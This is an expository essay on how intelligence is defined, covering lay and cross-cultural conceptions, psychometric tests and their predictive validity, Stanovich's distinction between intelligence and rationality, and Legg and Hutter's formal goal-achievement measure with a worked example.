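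Other researchers have found the same mixture. *Social and Emotional Intelligence* (2005) lists the components that Corinne Kosmitzki and Oliver John found in 1993, which include understanding people, dealing well with people, and "being warm and caring".

### Asking for a definition instead

In *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) asked 402 people in the United States "what does being intelligent mean to you?", without referring to an ideal person. The respondents were mostly under 30, had at least finished high school, and answered online in their own words in 2020. They also explained what knowing and remembering mean, and the researchers coded the answers by theme.

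People said that intelligence has many sides and mentioned solving problems, but they mentioned knowledge most. They rarely brought up intelligence, however, when defining knowing. This emphasis on knowledge is at odds with the goal-achievement definition. Knowledge helps an agent reach its goals, but many people would consider a retired scholar who knows a great deal and attempts very little highly intelligent.

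The results differ from those of 1981 partly because the questions differed. "What does being intelligent mean?" invites a short definition, while "what is an ideally intelligent person like?" invites a fuller description. The same person could sincerely answer "knowing a lot" to the first question and include honesty in their answer to the second.

### Other languages and cultures

The strongest evidence that some people include concern for others in intelligence comes from outside the English-speaking world, particularly from rural Africa. In the 1970s Robert Serpell asked Chewa adults in villages in eastern Zambia which local children they would choose for particular tasks, and why. He found that the word *nzelu*, which is close to "intelligence", combines cleverness with a kind of social responsibility, shown by a child whom adults can trust with an errand. Curry (2021), in *Street Smarts*,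 summarises the Chewa conception as centring on obedience and cooperation, which help the community to succeed as well as the individual.

In the 1980s, Pierre Dasen and his colleagues studied the corresponding term, *n'glouèlê*, among the Baoulé of Côte d'Ivoire by asking adults what children with this quality are like. Willingness to help was prominent in the answers, and the adults valued technical and intellectual skill mainly when a child used it for the good of the group. This is about the closest the studies come to a conception of intelligence that includes values.

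Elena Grigorenko and her colleagues interviewed members of a rural Luo community in western Kenya and reported in 2001 that people there used four words for what English speakers might call intelligence. Curry describes these as intelligence based on knowledge, on respect, on practice and on initiative. A Luo speaker can therefore praise a child's knowledge without commenting on the child's respect for others.

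East Asian results vary even within one place. *On Human Intelligence* reports that in 1997 Shih-ying Yang and Sternberg found five factors in Taiwanese conceptions of intelligence: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. Chen's 1994 study of Chinese conceptions found only nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory, with no social factor. The results may differ because of the studies' samples, methods or dates. In 2002, Woong Lim, Jonathan Plucker and Kyuhyeok Im found social competence in Korean conceptions, but they saw enough overlap with American ones to call their paper "We are more alike than we think we are".

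Differences can also be large between neighbours. Mallory Wober had members of two Ugandan peoples rate their word for intelligence on scales between opposite adjectives. According to Mauthe, the Baganda associated it with mental order and the Batoro with mental turmoil. Lynn Okagaki and Sternberg found in 1993 that Latino parents in the United States emphasised social competence, while white and Asian parents there emphasised analytical abilities.

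All of the studies in other languages have a translation problem. Oppong (2020), in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, writes that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence", so the philosopher Kwame Gyekye discussed two Akan words from Ghana, *nimdeε* (knowledge) and *nyansa* (wisdom). Gyekye's account of *nyansa* begins with "the ability to think out ways of making success in one's life", which sounds more like the goal-achievement definition than what English speakers usually mean by wisdom.

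Translating a word by only one of its English equivalents can mislead. The French word *conscience* means both conscience and consciousness, so a researcher who translated it only as "consciousness" might wrongly report that the French think consciousness can be guilty. Similarly, the Chewa word *nzelu* may cover some of what English speakers call intelligence and some of what they call wisdom or good character. If so, a Chewa speaker and an English speaker could agree about everything a particular child can do and wants to do, and differ only in which qualities they group under one word.

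Oppong concludes, more ambitiously, that Western models of intelligence are valid for the people whose ideas they represent but too limited to account for what other societies value. He wants psychologists to add models built from African conceptions. That is a good reason to study responsibility and practical wisdom in Zambian children, but it does not oblige anyone to call those qualities "intelligence" in English.

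### Curry's account

The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry accepts that different people call different things intelligent. In his view, to call someone intelligent is to say that they are comparatively good at solving intellectual problems the speaker thinks are worth solving. The ability is real whatever anyone thinks of it, but whether it counts as intelligence depends on who is judging.

Curry illustrates this with research by Sternberg and Grigorenko in Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95 percent of the children suffer from parasitic illnesses. The children treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. The researchers tested the children's knowledge of these remedies and also gave them conventional tests. Knowledge of the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of the school.

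Many families in Usenge see little use in school, so they may consider a child somewhat dull if she neglects herbal remedies to study books. Suppose a child there is excellent with herbs but reads poorly. Her uncle calls her intelligent, and an American teacher does not. Curry holds that neither is wrong, because the child is intelligent relative to the uncle's standard and unintelligent relative to the teacher's.

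This differs from the goal-achievement definition. Legg and Hutter ask how well agents reach their own goals, and Sternberg's definition of successful intelligence also uses the person's own standards. Curry thinks Sternberg is wrong about this, since people routinely judge others by standards those others don't share.

Curry also explains how concern for others could be part of intelligence for some speakers but not all. On a "thin" model of intelligence, such as one based only on abstract reasoning, calling people intelligent implies nothing about what they believe or want. On a "thick" model, intelligence may include true beliefs, wise desires or traits of character. The Baoulé adults who prized willingness to help seem to have had a thick model. But Curry maintains that any model of intelligence must be about how well people solve problems, so a kind person who could not solve any would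 not count as intelligent under either type.

One difficulty with "worth solving" is that people call a forger or a bank robber clever, though few of them think robbing the bank was worth doing. Curry could reasonably reply that they find the problem intellectually challenging, which is his standard for general intelligence. But that reply concedes that a speaker can admire how someone solves a problem while condemning the aim, as we would expect if most English speakers use a fairly thin model when they talk about criminals.

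### How far ordinary usage settles the matter

Curry studies the intelligence that people attribute to each other in daily life. A psychologist who studies the general factor, *g*, can answer that this is a different subject, and that a scientific category need not follow everyday usage. Zoologists, for example, stopped classifying whales as fish without surveying the public. If *g* predicts how people do at school and at work, the fact that a supermarket shopper would add "admits mistakes" is no reason to change it.

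*An Historical Causal-Chain Theory of Conceptions of Intelligence* (2023) points to a more basic disagreement, about what gives words their meaning. Every conception of intelligence presupposes some answer. If "intelligence" means whatever features people associate with it, surveys of lay conceptions are direct evidence about what it is. But the word may be more like "gold". People talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic number, and many of their beliefs about it were false. Sternberg (2012) allows for this possibility in *The Concept of intelligence*, where he writes that everyone has a conception of intelligence but no one knows for certain what it actually is.

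The comparison with gold works only if the word "intelligence" refers to one real thing. Boring's stable test scores are some evidence that it does, at least for the abilities the tests cover. The case for including a social conscience is weaker, because nobody has shown that it belongs to the same underlying thing as reasoning. People may list it because they admire it, or because they take it as a sign of intelligence. Just as a large vocabulary suggests that someone learns quickly, thoughtful behaviour towards others may suggest that someone is observant.

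A survey that collects typical features cannot show whether a feature is part of intelligence or only a sign of it. A better test would be to describe two people who reason, learn and solve problems equally well, one generous and one cruel, and ask respondents whether one is more intelligent. If respondents said the two were equally intelligent, kindness would be at most a sign. If they consistently chose the generous one, ordinary usage would support the value-inclusive definition.

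Even a clear result would bear on only one of Carnap's criteria, similarity. But scientists can't ignore such a result when they speak to the public. Coane and colleagues argue that researchers need to know what laypeople mean by intelligence to report findings without distortion. A parent who hears that a child has "low intelligence" may take this as a judgment of the child's good sense and decency, when the psychologist was only reporting a score on a test of reasoning and vocabulary.

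## Do intelligence tests measure the ability to reach goals?

An IQ score shows how well someone did on tasks that an examiner chose. Robert Sternberg defines successful intelligence as skill in attaining whatever you want in life within your culture, and people mostly choose those goals for themselves. If the people who do well on the tests are also the ones who get what they want, a psychologist could still use the score as an indirect measure of the ability to reach goals.

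### How Spearman inferred a general factor

Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, studied 24 children at a village school. He tested how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, lights and weights. He also obtained three gradings of their intelligence, one for cleverness at school and two for common sense outside it. The nine correlations between a sensory test and a grading were all positive and averaged 0.38.

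Spearman argued that crude measurement makes a correlation like this look much weaker than the true relationship. He demonstrated this with a shooting target marked with numbered bands. A man and a woman each fired at the same series of bands more than once. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Spearman divided 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 and got almost exactly 1, which was the right answer because the two had been aiming at the same bands.

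He then treated the gradings as imperfect measures of one quantity and the sensory tests as imperfect measures of another. The average correlation was 0.55 among the gradings and 0.25 among the sensory tests. Dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 again gives about 1. Spearman concluded that what the gradings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common.

At a second school, Spearman found a regular order among the subjects. Classics had the highest average correlation with the others (0.77), followed by French, English and mathematics (0.67). The ability to tell pitches apart correlated with the four subjects in the same order, from 0.66 for classics down to 0.45 for mathematics. He explained the order by proposing that every subject draws on one common function, some more heavily than others, and also on something specific to itself.

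Twenty-four children are too few to establish a perfect correlation, and Spearman himself called "general intelligence" a provisional term. He left open what it was and whether it was one function or several. Kyllonen's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* describes a rival explanation. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small mental connections, and that scores on two tests correlate because the samples overlap. On either explanation, the general factor summarises how people's performances correlate across tasks, and Spearman could estimate it without knowing what the children wanted or whether they got it.

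### Boring's comparison with power

Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, but he did not think the tests measured how well people do in general. He compared tested intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work an engine can do in a given time. He compared a special ability, such as surgery, to a machine that uses the power, and thought it "folly to bet one's fortune on the power, forgetting the machine". The army had found competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and Boring inferred only that they had acquired their skill relatively late.

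He made one statistical mistake, taking a correlation of 0.6 between a skill and the tests to mean that the skill is 60 percent intelligence. Spearman had already pointed out that a factor's influence depends on the square of the correlation, which makes it 36 percent. By the same calculation, correlations of 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to 4 and 9 percent.

Sternberg (2021), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, objects that the test-based definition is circular, favours new tests that agree with the old ones, and reduces intelligence to what was easy to measure in 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built their test from school-like tasks. Circularity does little harm to a provisional definition like Boring's, but the objection about new tests is more serious. If a good test of choosing sensible goals correlated only weakly with existing IQ tests, the weak correlation would count against the new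 test under the test-based definition, even though the old tests might have missed something.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Spearman's successors found more structure in the scores. In 1938 L. L. Thurstone gave a wider range of tests to college students and found narrower abilities, including verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and memory. Later researchers showed that Spearman and Thurstone could both be right, since a test score can depend on a general factor, a group factor and something specific to the test. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished fluid ability (roughly, reasoning about unfamiliar problems) from crystallised ability (acquired knowledge and skills). John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data from most of a century of research, and in 1993 published a three-level model.

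The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines their work into three levels, with about 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, eight to ten broad ones in the middle, and the general factor at the top. For example, a puzzle in which you work out which figure completes a pattern tests induction, a narrow ability that belongs to the broad ability of fluid reasoning. Fluid reasoning is nearly identical to the general factor. Kyllonen reports that across models of this family, the general factor accounts for 30 to 70 percent of the differences between people on any one test.

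Critics complain that the model includes too many abilities on too little evidence. Wendy Johnson, who helped to develop a rival model, made a remark that is more relevant to goals: "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it". Test designers have put in a great deal, including tests of foresight and planning that the US Army Air Forces wrote during the Second World War. But a test of planning normally supplies the goal and ends within the hour. A model built from such tests will therefore not show whether some people are unusually good at deciding what to pursue, or at sticking to a plan for ten years. The same limitation applies when AI researchers use the model to test their systems.

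### Wechsler's definition and Wechsler's tests

David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, defined intelligence much more broadly than Boring did. He described it as a person's overall capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment" (quoted in Gignac and Szodorai, 2024, *Defining intelligence*). This is close to a goal-achievement definition, since acting purposefully means acting for a goal.

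Wechsler's tests ask people to define words, repeat strings of digits, do arithmetic and arrange coloured blocks to match a design. The only purpose they need is to do well, and the only environment they have to deal with is a quiet room with a patient examiner. Wechsler wrote in the 1940s that drive and other "non-intellective" factors contribute to intelligent behaviour, and that tests would not measure all of intelligence until they covered these factors. He could therefore consistently hold his wide definition and use the tests as a partial measure. A parent or employer who treats the score as a measure of everything in the definition is misreading it.

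### Is there a separate practical intelligence?

In his theory of successful intelligence, Sternberg argues that people get what they want by combining analytical, creative and practical abilities, and that conventional tests mostly measure the analytical ones. Test problems tend to be abstract, clearly defined and strictly timed, with one correct answer, and he notes that problems in life are mostly the opposite. For example, the owner of a failing restaurant first has to work out whether the problem is the food, the rent or the staff. There may be several decent solutions, and she won't be told which was best.

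Some of his evidence for a separate practical intelligence comes from Usenge in Kenya, where children who knew more about herbal remedies did no better on conventional tests. He and his colleagues also wrote tests of tacit knowledge, the unspoken know-how that people pick up at work. A manager might read about an awkward situation at work and rate several ways of handling it. The more closely the ratings match those of experts, the better the score.

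Psychometricians, the psychologists who specialise in mental measurement, were unconvinced. Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that the evidence was too thin to establish a practical ability that is both separate from *g* and as good at predicting success. Older data from Spearman's village school are consistent with her view. Cleverness in class and common sense outside it correlated at 0.84, though Spearman worried that the people grading the children might share the same prejudices. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (2023), Cucina and Hayes averaged 11 studies with 3,372 people and found a correlation of 0.50 between general mental ability and knowledge of one's job. An employer who tests job knowledge to avoid testing intelligence is therefore still partly testing intelligence.

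These numbers are evidence against a practical ability wholly independent of the general factor. The tests could still miss a good deal of practical knowledge, since a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people. The Usenge result shows that, in one village, one kind of practical knowledge need not rise with test scores. It would take much more evidence to show that a single practical ability makes people good at herbal remedies, selling insurance and repairing cars.

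Sternberg's better evidence may be the rise in scores over time. Average IQs rose by roughly 30 points during the twentieth century in every country studied (at least 14). An average adult of 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 2000, lower than 97 or 98 percent of people. It is hard to believe that half the adults of 1900 were that bad at getting what they wanted. Sternberg attributes the rise to the environment, including more schooling and technology. If he is right, much of what the tests measure is skill at the kind of thinking that one sort of society teaches.

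### Stanovich's distinction between intelligence and rationality

The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks intelligence tests measure something real and important, and he doesn't want to broaden the meaning of "intelligence". He argues that good thinking also requires rationality, which Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, divide into two parts. The first, instrumental rationality, is taking appropriate action given your goals and beliefs, which is very close to the goal-achievement definition of intelligence. The second is holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Common IQ tests don't directly measure either part.

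That alone proves little, because people who do well on IQ tests might also be the rational ones. Stanovich therefore looked at how people with different scores handle reasoning problems. *Rational and Irrational Thought*, his 2009 article in Scientific American, includes this problem. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

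The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. More than 80 percent of people answer that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Most people can work out the answer when "cannot be determined" is not an option, or when someone tells them to consider every possibility, so they have the capacity but don't use it. People with high IQs are only slightly more likely to use it unprompted. An IQ test gives clear instructions and a reason to try hard, so it measures the capacity but is a poor measure of the disposition to use it unprompted.

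Other failures come from missing knowledge, which Stanovich calls a gap in "mindware". Suppose a virus infects one person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every infection but also wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of being infected, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones. When asked for this chance, people most often say 95 percent, and even clever people get it wrong if nobody has taught them about base rates.

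People also favor their own side when they judge. Stanovich and West told one group of Americans about a dangerous German car and another group about an equally dangerous American one. In the first group, 78 percent thought the United States should ban sales of the German car, but only 51 percent of the second group thought Germany should ban the American one.

The correlations with IQ are mostly low. The Scientific American article gives 0.20 to 0.30 for avoiding mental shortcuts and 0.25 to 0.35 for having the necessary mindware. Bias towards one's own side is almost unrelated to intelligence, at least among university students. Stanovich and West report that several classic errors, such as letting a problem's wording affect the answer, are also nearly unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem.

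A single puzzle is a noisy measure, like one shot at Spearman's target, so it will correlate weakly with almost anything. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later combined many such tasks into one long test of rationality, published in 2016, and its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. So intelligence and rationality overlap far more than the results for single puzzles suggest. A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half of the variation between people unexplained, so many clever people could still reason badly.

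Stanovich calls this condition dysrationalia, by analogy with dyslexia, and defines it as an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. One example in his book, also titled *What Intelligence Tests Miss*, is George W. Bush, whose IQ was around 120 and whom even some allies described as incurious. The example is awkward because Bush had won two presidential elections, and few people at any IQ reach a goal that difficult. He may have been careless about evidence, but it is harder to argue that he was bad at reaching his goals.

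Stanovich also argues from ordinary speech. People readily describe someone as smart but acting foolishly. If intelligence meant acting in the best way, the description would contradict itself, like "a punctual man who is always late". Yet everyone understands it, which suggests that people already distinguish intelligence from rationality. Stanovich calls a definition of intelligence broad if it covers more than the tests measure, so by his usage even Legg and Hutter's is broad.

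This is a good argument against equating intelligence with acting well on every occasion, but few people equate the two. If intelligence is defined as a general ability, an intelligent person can have lapses, just as a chess grandmaster can blunder away a queen. A goal-achievement definition has more trouble with a brilliant person whose plans fail year after year because of bad reasoning. Most of us would call that person intelligent, but Legg and Hutter's definition gives us much less reason to.

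### What test scores predict

Intelligence test scores correlate fairly strongly with school grades. In a 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, Bettina Roth and her colleagues put the correlation at 0.54. In 2007, Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that followed people over time and found that test scores correlated at about 0.56 with later education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* also reports that test scores are consistently related to several kinds of success.

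How well intelligence tests predict job performance is more disputed. For years the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. According to *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, the raw correlations were around 0.2 to 0.3, and statistical corrections doubled them.

One correction deals with restriction of range. Height predicts scoring less well among professional basketball players than it would among people in general, because nearly all the players are tall. Similarly, if a firm hires only people with high test scores, the scores will seem to matter little among its staff, so researchers adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that researchers took the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants before hiring,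 where the restriction can be severe, and applied it to all the studies. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested current employees, most of whom had not been hired for their test scores. Without this overcorrection, the correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.31, below structured interviews (0.42) and tests of job knowledge (0.40).

More recent data give an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation is 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after.

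Cucina and Hayes reply that these studies rely on supervisors' ratings, which depend on office politics and on how much of the work a supervisor sees. In an older set of studies, they found that intelligence test scores had a correlation of 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but 0.49 with hands-on tests of job tasks. In ten US Navy training schools, the correlation with performance in training was about 0.55. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, also found that how well test scores predict performance depends on how performance is measured and how complex the job is.

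The dispute continues. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) calls the lower estimates "flawed and misleading", and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) defends the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. Both sides could be largely right, because test scores seem to predict how well people learn a job and how well they can do it, but are much worse at predicting how satisfied their boss will be.

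Whether these studies support the goal-achievement definition depends on whose goals they measure. Teachers set the standard for grades, and employers set it for ratings and hands-on tests. Income comes closer to something people want for themselves, and it has the weakest correlation of Strenze's three, but it is still a poor guide to whether people reach their goals. A nurse who turned down a job in finance may have exactly the life she wanted. None of these meta-analyses tests Sternberg's idea of success directly, which would require asking people at twenty what they want from life and returning at fifty to see whether they got it.

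The results make it likely that tested intelligence helps with a wide range of goals, because nearly all of those goals require learning something new. But a trait can predict success without being the ability to succeed, as height does in basketball.

### One definition for people and machines

Gignac and Szodorai try to combine the two traditions. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. They define artificial intelligence the same way, except that a machine uses computational algorithms. To measure intelligence, they replace the novel goal with a novel standardised task that has agreed correct answers.

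That replacement makes testing possible, but the goals are again the examiner's. Gignac and Szodorai note that a chess program has the goal of winning only because programmers gave it that goal. Similarly, a person taking an IQ test works toward a goal set by the examiner. Gignac and Szodorai's definition covers how well someone reaches a goal set by someone else, and leaves out skill in finding goals worth having.

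They think Legg and Hutter's definition should have required the goals to be novel. A surgeon removing her thousandth appendix achieves a difficult goal, but mainly through expertise. Legg and Hutter could answer that a wide range of environments will include many unfamiliar ones, so expertise in a single task would not help an agent much.

The two definitions disagree more deeply about maximal capacity. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence by what people can do at their best, and they cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. On their definition, a man who could solve almost any problem but spends his days idle is highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formal measure depends on what an agent actually achieves, so he would get a low score unless his goal was to be idle.

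## How does the definition of intelligence as goal achievement work?

The psychologists' tests are of little use for comparing machines. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that a child who can repeat a long string of digits tends to have other mental abilities too, but even a very limited computer can repeat one. AI researchers wanted a definition that would fit a program, a bee and a person equally well, and several of them defined an intelligent system as one that reaches its goals.

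### The informal versions

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave an early version of this definition in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), their lecture on receiving computer science's Turing Award. They judged a system's intelligence by how well it achieves "stated ends" when its surroundings are varied, difficult and complex. A payroll program achieves its end every month, but it wouldn't count as intelligent by this measure because it handles only situations its programmer foresaw. Newell and Simon also proposed in the lecture that only systems that manipulate symbols can be generally intelligent. That is a claim about how intelligence works, and the definition doesn't depend on it.

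Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, added uncertainty to the definition by counting an action as appropriate if it makes success more probable, so an intelligent act can still fail. He also wanted the definition to cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build, and from an insect to Einstein. In his view, a creature can be intelligent without learning, because a bee that navigates by instinct already acts successfully, though learning makes a creature more intelligent.

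Albus was unusually explicit about where goals come from. In his account, designers and operators set a machine's ultimate goal, and natural selection sets an animal's, which is to spread its genes. This fits bees better than people, because it implies that a childless composer who wrote exactly the music she wanted to write failed at her ultimate goal, and few people would think her less intelligent for that. Albus also acknowledged that intelligence serves all kinds of ends, including cooperation, raising offspring, deception, aggression and war.

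McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes muscle, money and equipment. A crowbar helps a burglar get through a door faster, but it doesn't make him more intelligent. It is hard to say which part of an ability is computational, and McCarthy conceded that nobody could yet say in general what kinds of computation should be called intelligent. He thought that chess programs made up for a lack of understanding by doing thousands or millions of times as much calculation as a human player. So he considered how a system reached its goal, as well as whether it did.

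The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", a definition Legg and Hutter include in their collection. This rules out the thermostat, but a system could meet the definition in a single complex environment. Deep Blue does well by this definition, since beating the world champion at chess is a complex goal by most standards. It does badly by Legg and Hutter's own definition, which draws on features shared by many published definitions and requires a wide range of environments. Goertzel may have meant something closer to their definition than his wording suggests. Legg and Hutter report that he expected an AI system of his own to do very well on the ranking from which they derived their measure.

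None of the five versions specifies what the goals should be. They differ over what makes reaching a goal impressive, and only Legg and Hutter turned their answer into a formula.

### What the agent and the environment exchange

The formal definition begins with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action, the environment sends a new observation and reward, and the cycle repeats. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the agent can observe "cold", "warm" or "hot", with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3. This is like adjusting a shower, where the actions are turns of the tap and the person gradually learns which ones lead to warm water.

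Mathematically, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. An environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The definition doesn't restrict how an agent works internally, so an agent could be a program, an enormous table of prepared answers or a person pressing buttons.

The definition includes a reward so that the agent can find out what its goal is. Building a goal into the agent would restrict it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would work only for agents that understand language. Legg and Hutter therefore borrowed the method of animal trainers. A dog wants treats, so a trainer can teach it almost any trick by deciding which behaviour earns one. Likewise, the agent always seeks reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

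The goal is therefore part of the environment. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments, even though the board and rules are the same. An agent that does well in a wide range of environments must also be able to pursue a wide range of goals.

This method has a drawback that researchers already knew from work with animals. A low score can mean that the agent couldn't do the task, or that it never worked out what the task was. A person who is told "try to checkmate the king" has a large advantage over one who gets a single number at the end of each game.

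### Adding up the rewards

The next step is to measure how well an agent does in one environment. Which of two agents does better can depend on how many rounds we count. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, averaging 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900.

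A common solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage per round, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead it is worth planning. A discount of 5 percent per round gives a horizon of about 20 rounds, which is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead required that the total reward an environment can ever give be no more than 1. The timing can then vary, with most of the reward coming early in some environments and later in others.

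They write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ:

V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. V is an expected value because both the agent and the environment may involve chance. An agent that earns all the available reward in half of its attempts and none in the other half has a V of 0.5.

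Some environments reward planning. In one of their examples, an agent at a playground slide gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. The agent will rest forever if it considers only the next reward, so it has to look two rewards ahead to choose to climb.

### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results from every computable environment into a single score. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities. Coin tosses qualify because a program can calculate the odds, even though it can't predict the tosses. There are infinitely many computable environments, so a plain average is impossible and some have to count for more than others.

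Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that if several hypotheses fit the evidence, we should prefer the simplest. For example, someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and most people would agree, because "add two each time" is so much simpler. If simple environments count for more, an agent that reasons this way will score higher on average.

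The definition measures an environment's complexity by the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K(μ). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a typical string of a trillion random digits needs a program about as long as the string itself. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight, so its weight is 2^(−K(μ)).

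Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Such an environment would have a low weight because it is complex, even though every agent would score perfectly in it.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ(π), is the sum of its results, each multiplied by the environment's weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

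Legg and Hutter checked that their definition ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, one with a longer memory scores higher still, and one that also plans ahead scores highest of the four. The table-keeping agent also outranks Deep Blue, which performs poorly at almost everything except chess. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, ranks highest overall.

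### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 3. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A generalist does fairly well in all of them, while a specialist is perfect in the simplest and poor in the others.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's V | Specialist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
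| Weighted total (Υ) | | | 0.325 | 0.275 |

The generalist's total is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.325. The specialist's is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.275. The generalist scores higher overall, even though the specialist does better in the environment with the largest weight.

Now suppose that B and C differ only in their rewards. In both, the agent meets an injured bystander. B rewards the agent for helping him, and C rewards it for hurting him further. Giving the two the same complexity is realistic, because a programmer could turn one into the other with a short instruction that reverses the reward.

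If the generalist refuses to hurt anyone, it scores 0 in C. Its total falls to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.2625, which is below the specialist's. It loses its lead only because of this refusal, since it can still do everything it could do before, including work out what C rewards.

An equally able agent with the opposite character, which hurts the bystander in both environments, also gets 0.2625. So the measure is value-neutral in the sense that it scores kindness and cruelty alike. But both agents score lower than one that helps when helping is rewarded and hurts when hurting is rewarded, which gets the full 0.325. The measure places no condition on an agent's aims, but it gives a lower score to any agent that keeps its own aims regardless of reward.

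The informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals", could refer to the agent's own goals or to any goals that someone might set it. If it means the agent's own goals, the generalist that refuses to hurt the bystander hasn't failed. But the formula measures success at the goals that the environments set. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. His argument relies on a goal-achievement definition of intelligence, and it is about agents that have goals of their own.

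Legg and Hutter could answer that they designed the measure for agents whose only goal is reward. The measure is reasonable for an engineer who wants a machine that will do whatever job people give it. It is much less reasonable when applied to people, since we don't usually think a surgeon is less intelligent for refusing to poison a patient for money.

They respond similarly to critics who complain that the definition omits consciousness, emotion, love and the soul. These matter to the measure only if they measurably affect performance. Love would therefore raise an agent's score in environments where it helped the agent earn reward, and lower the score where it hindered the agent.

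### The score is impossible to compute

To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. Computer scientists call this the halting problem. Because of it, nobody can calculate K exactly, which *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists as a major limitation of the measure.

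Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't also have to be a test, and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Boring's definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests test has the same weakness, since someone could write a program that answers IQ questions and can do nothing else.

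The reply is convincing as long as someone can approximate the score. Legg and Veness (2011) did this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time, and using each program as an environment. This method produces long programs more rarely than short ones, in the proportion the formula requires, so they didn't need to calculate K. They discarded any program that ran for too long.

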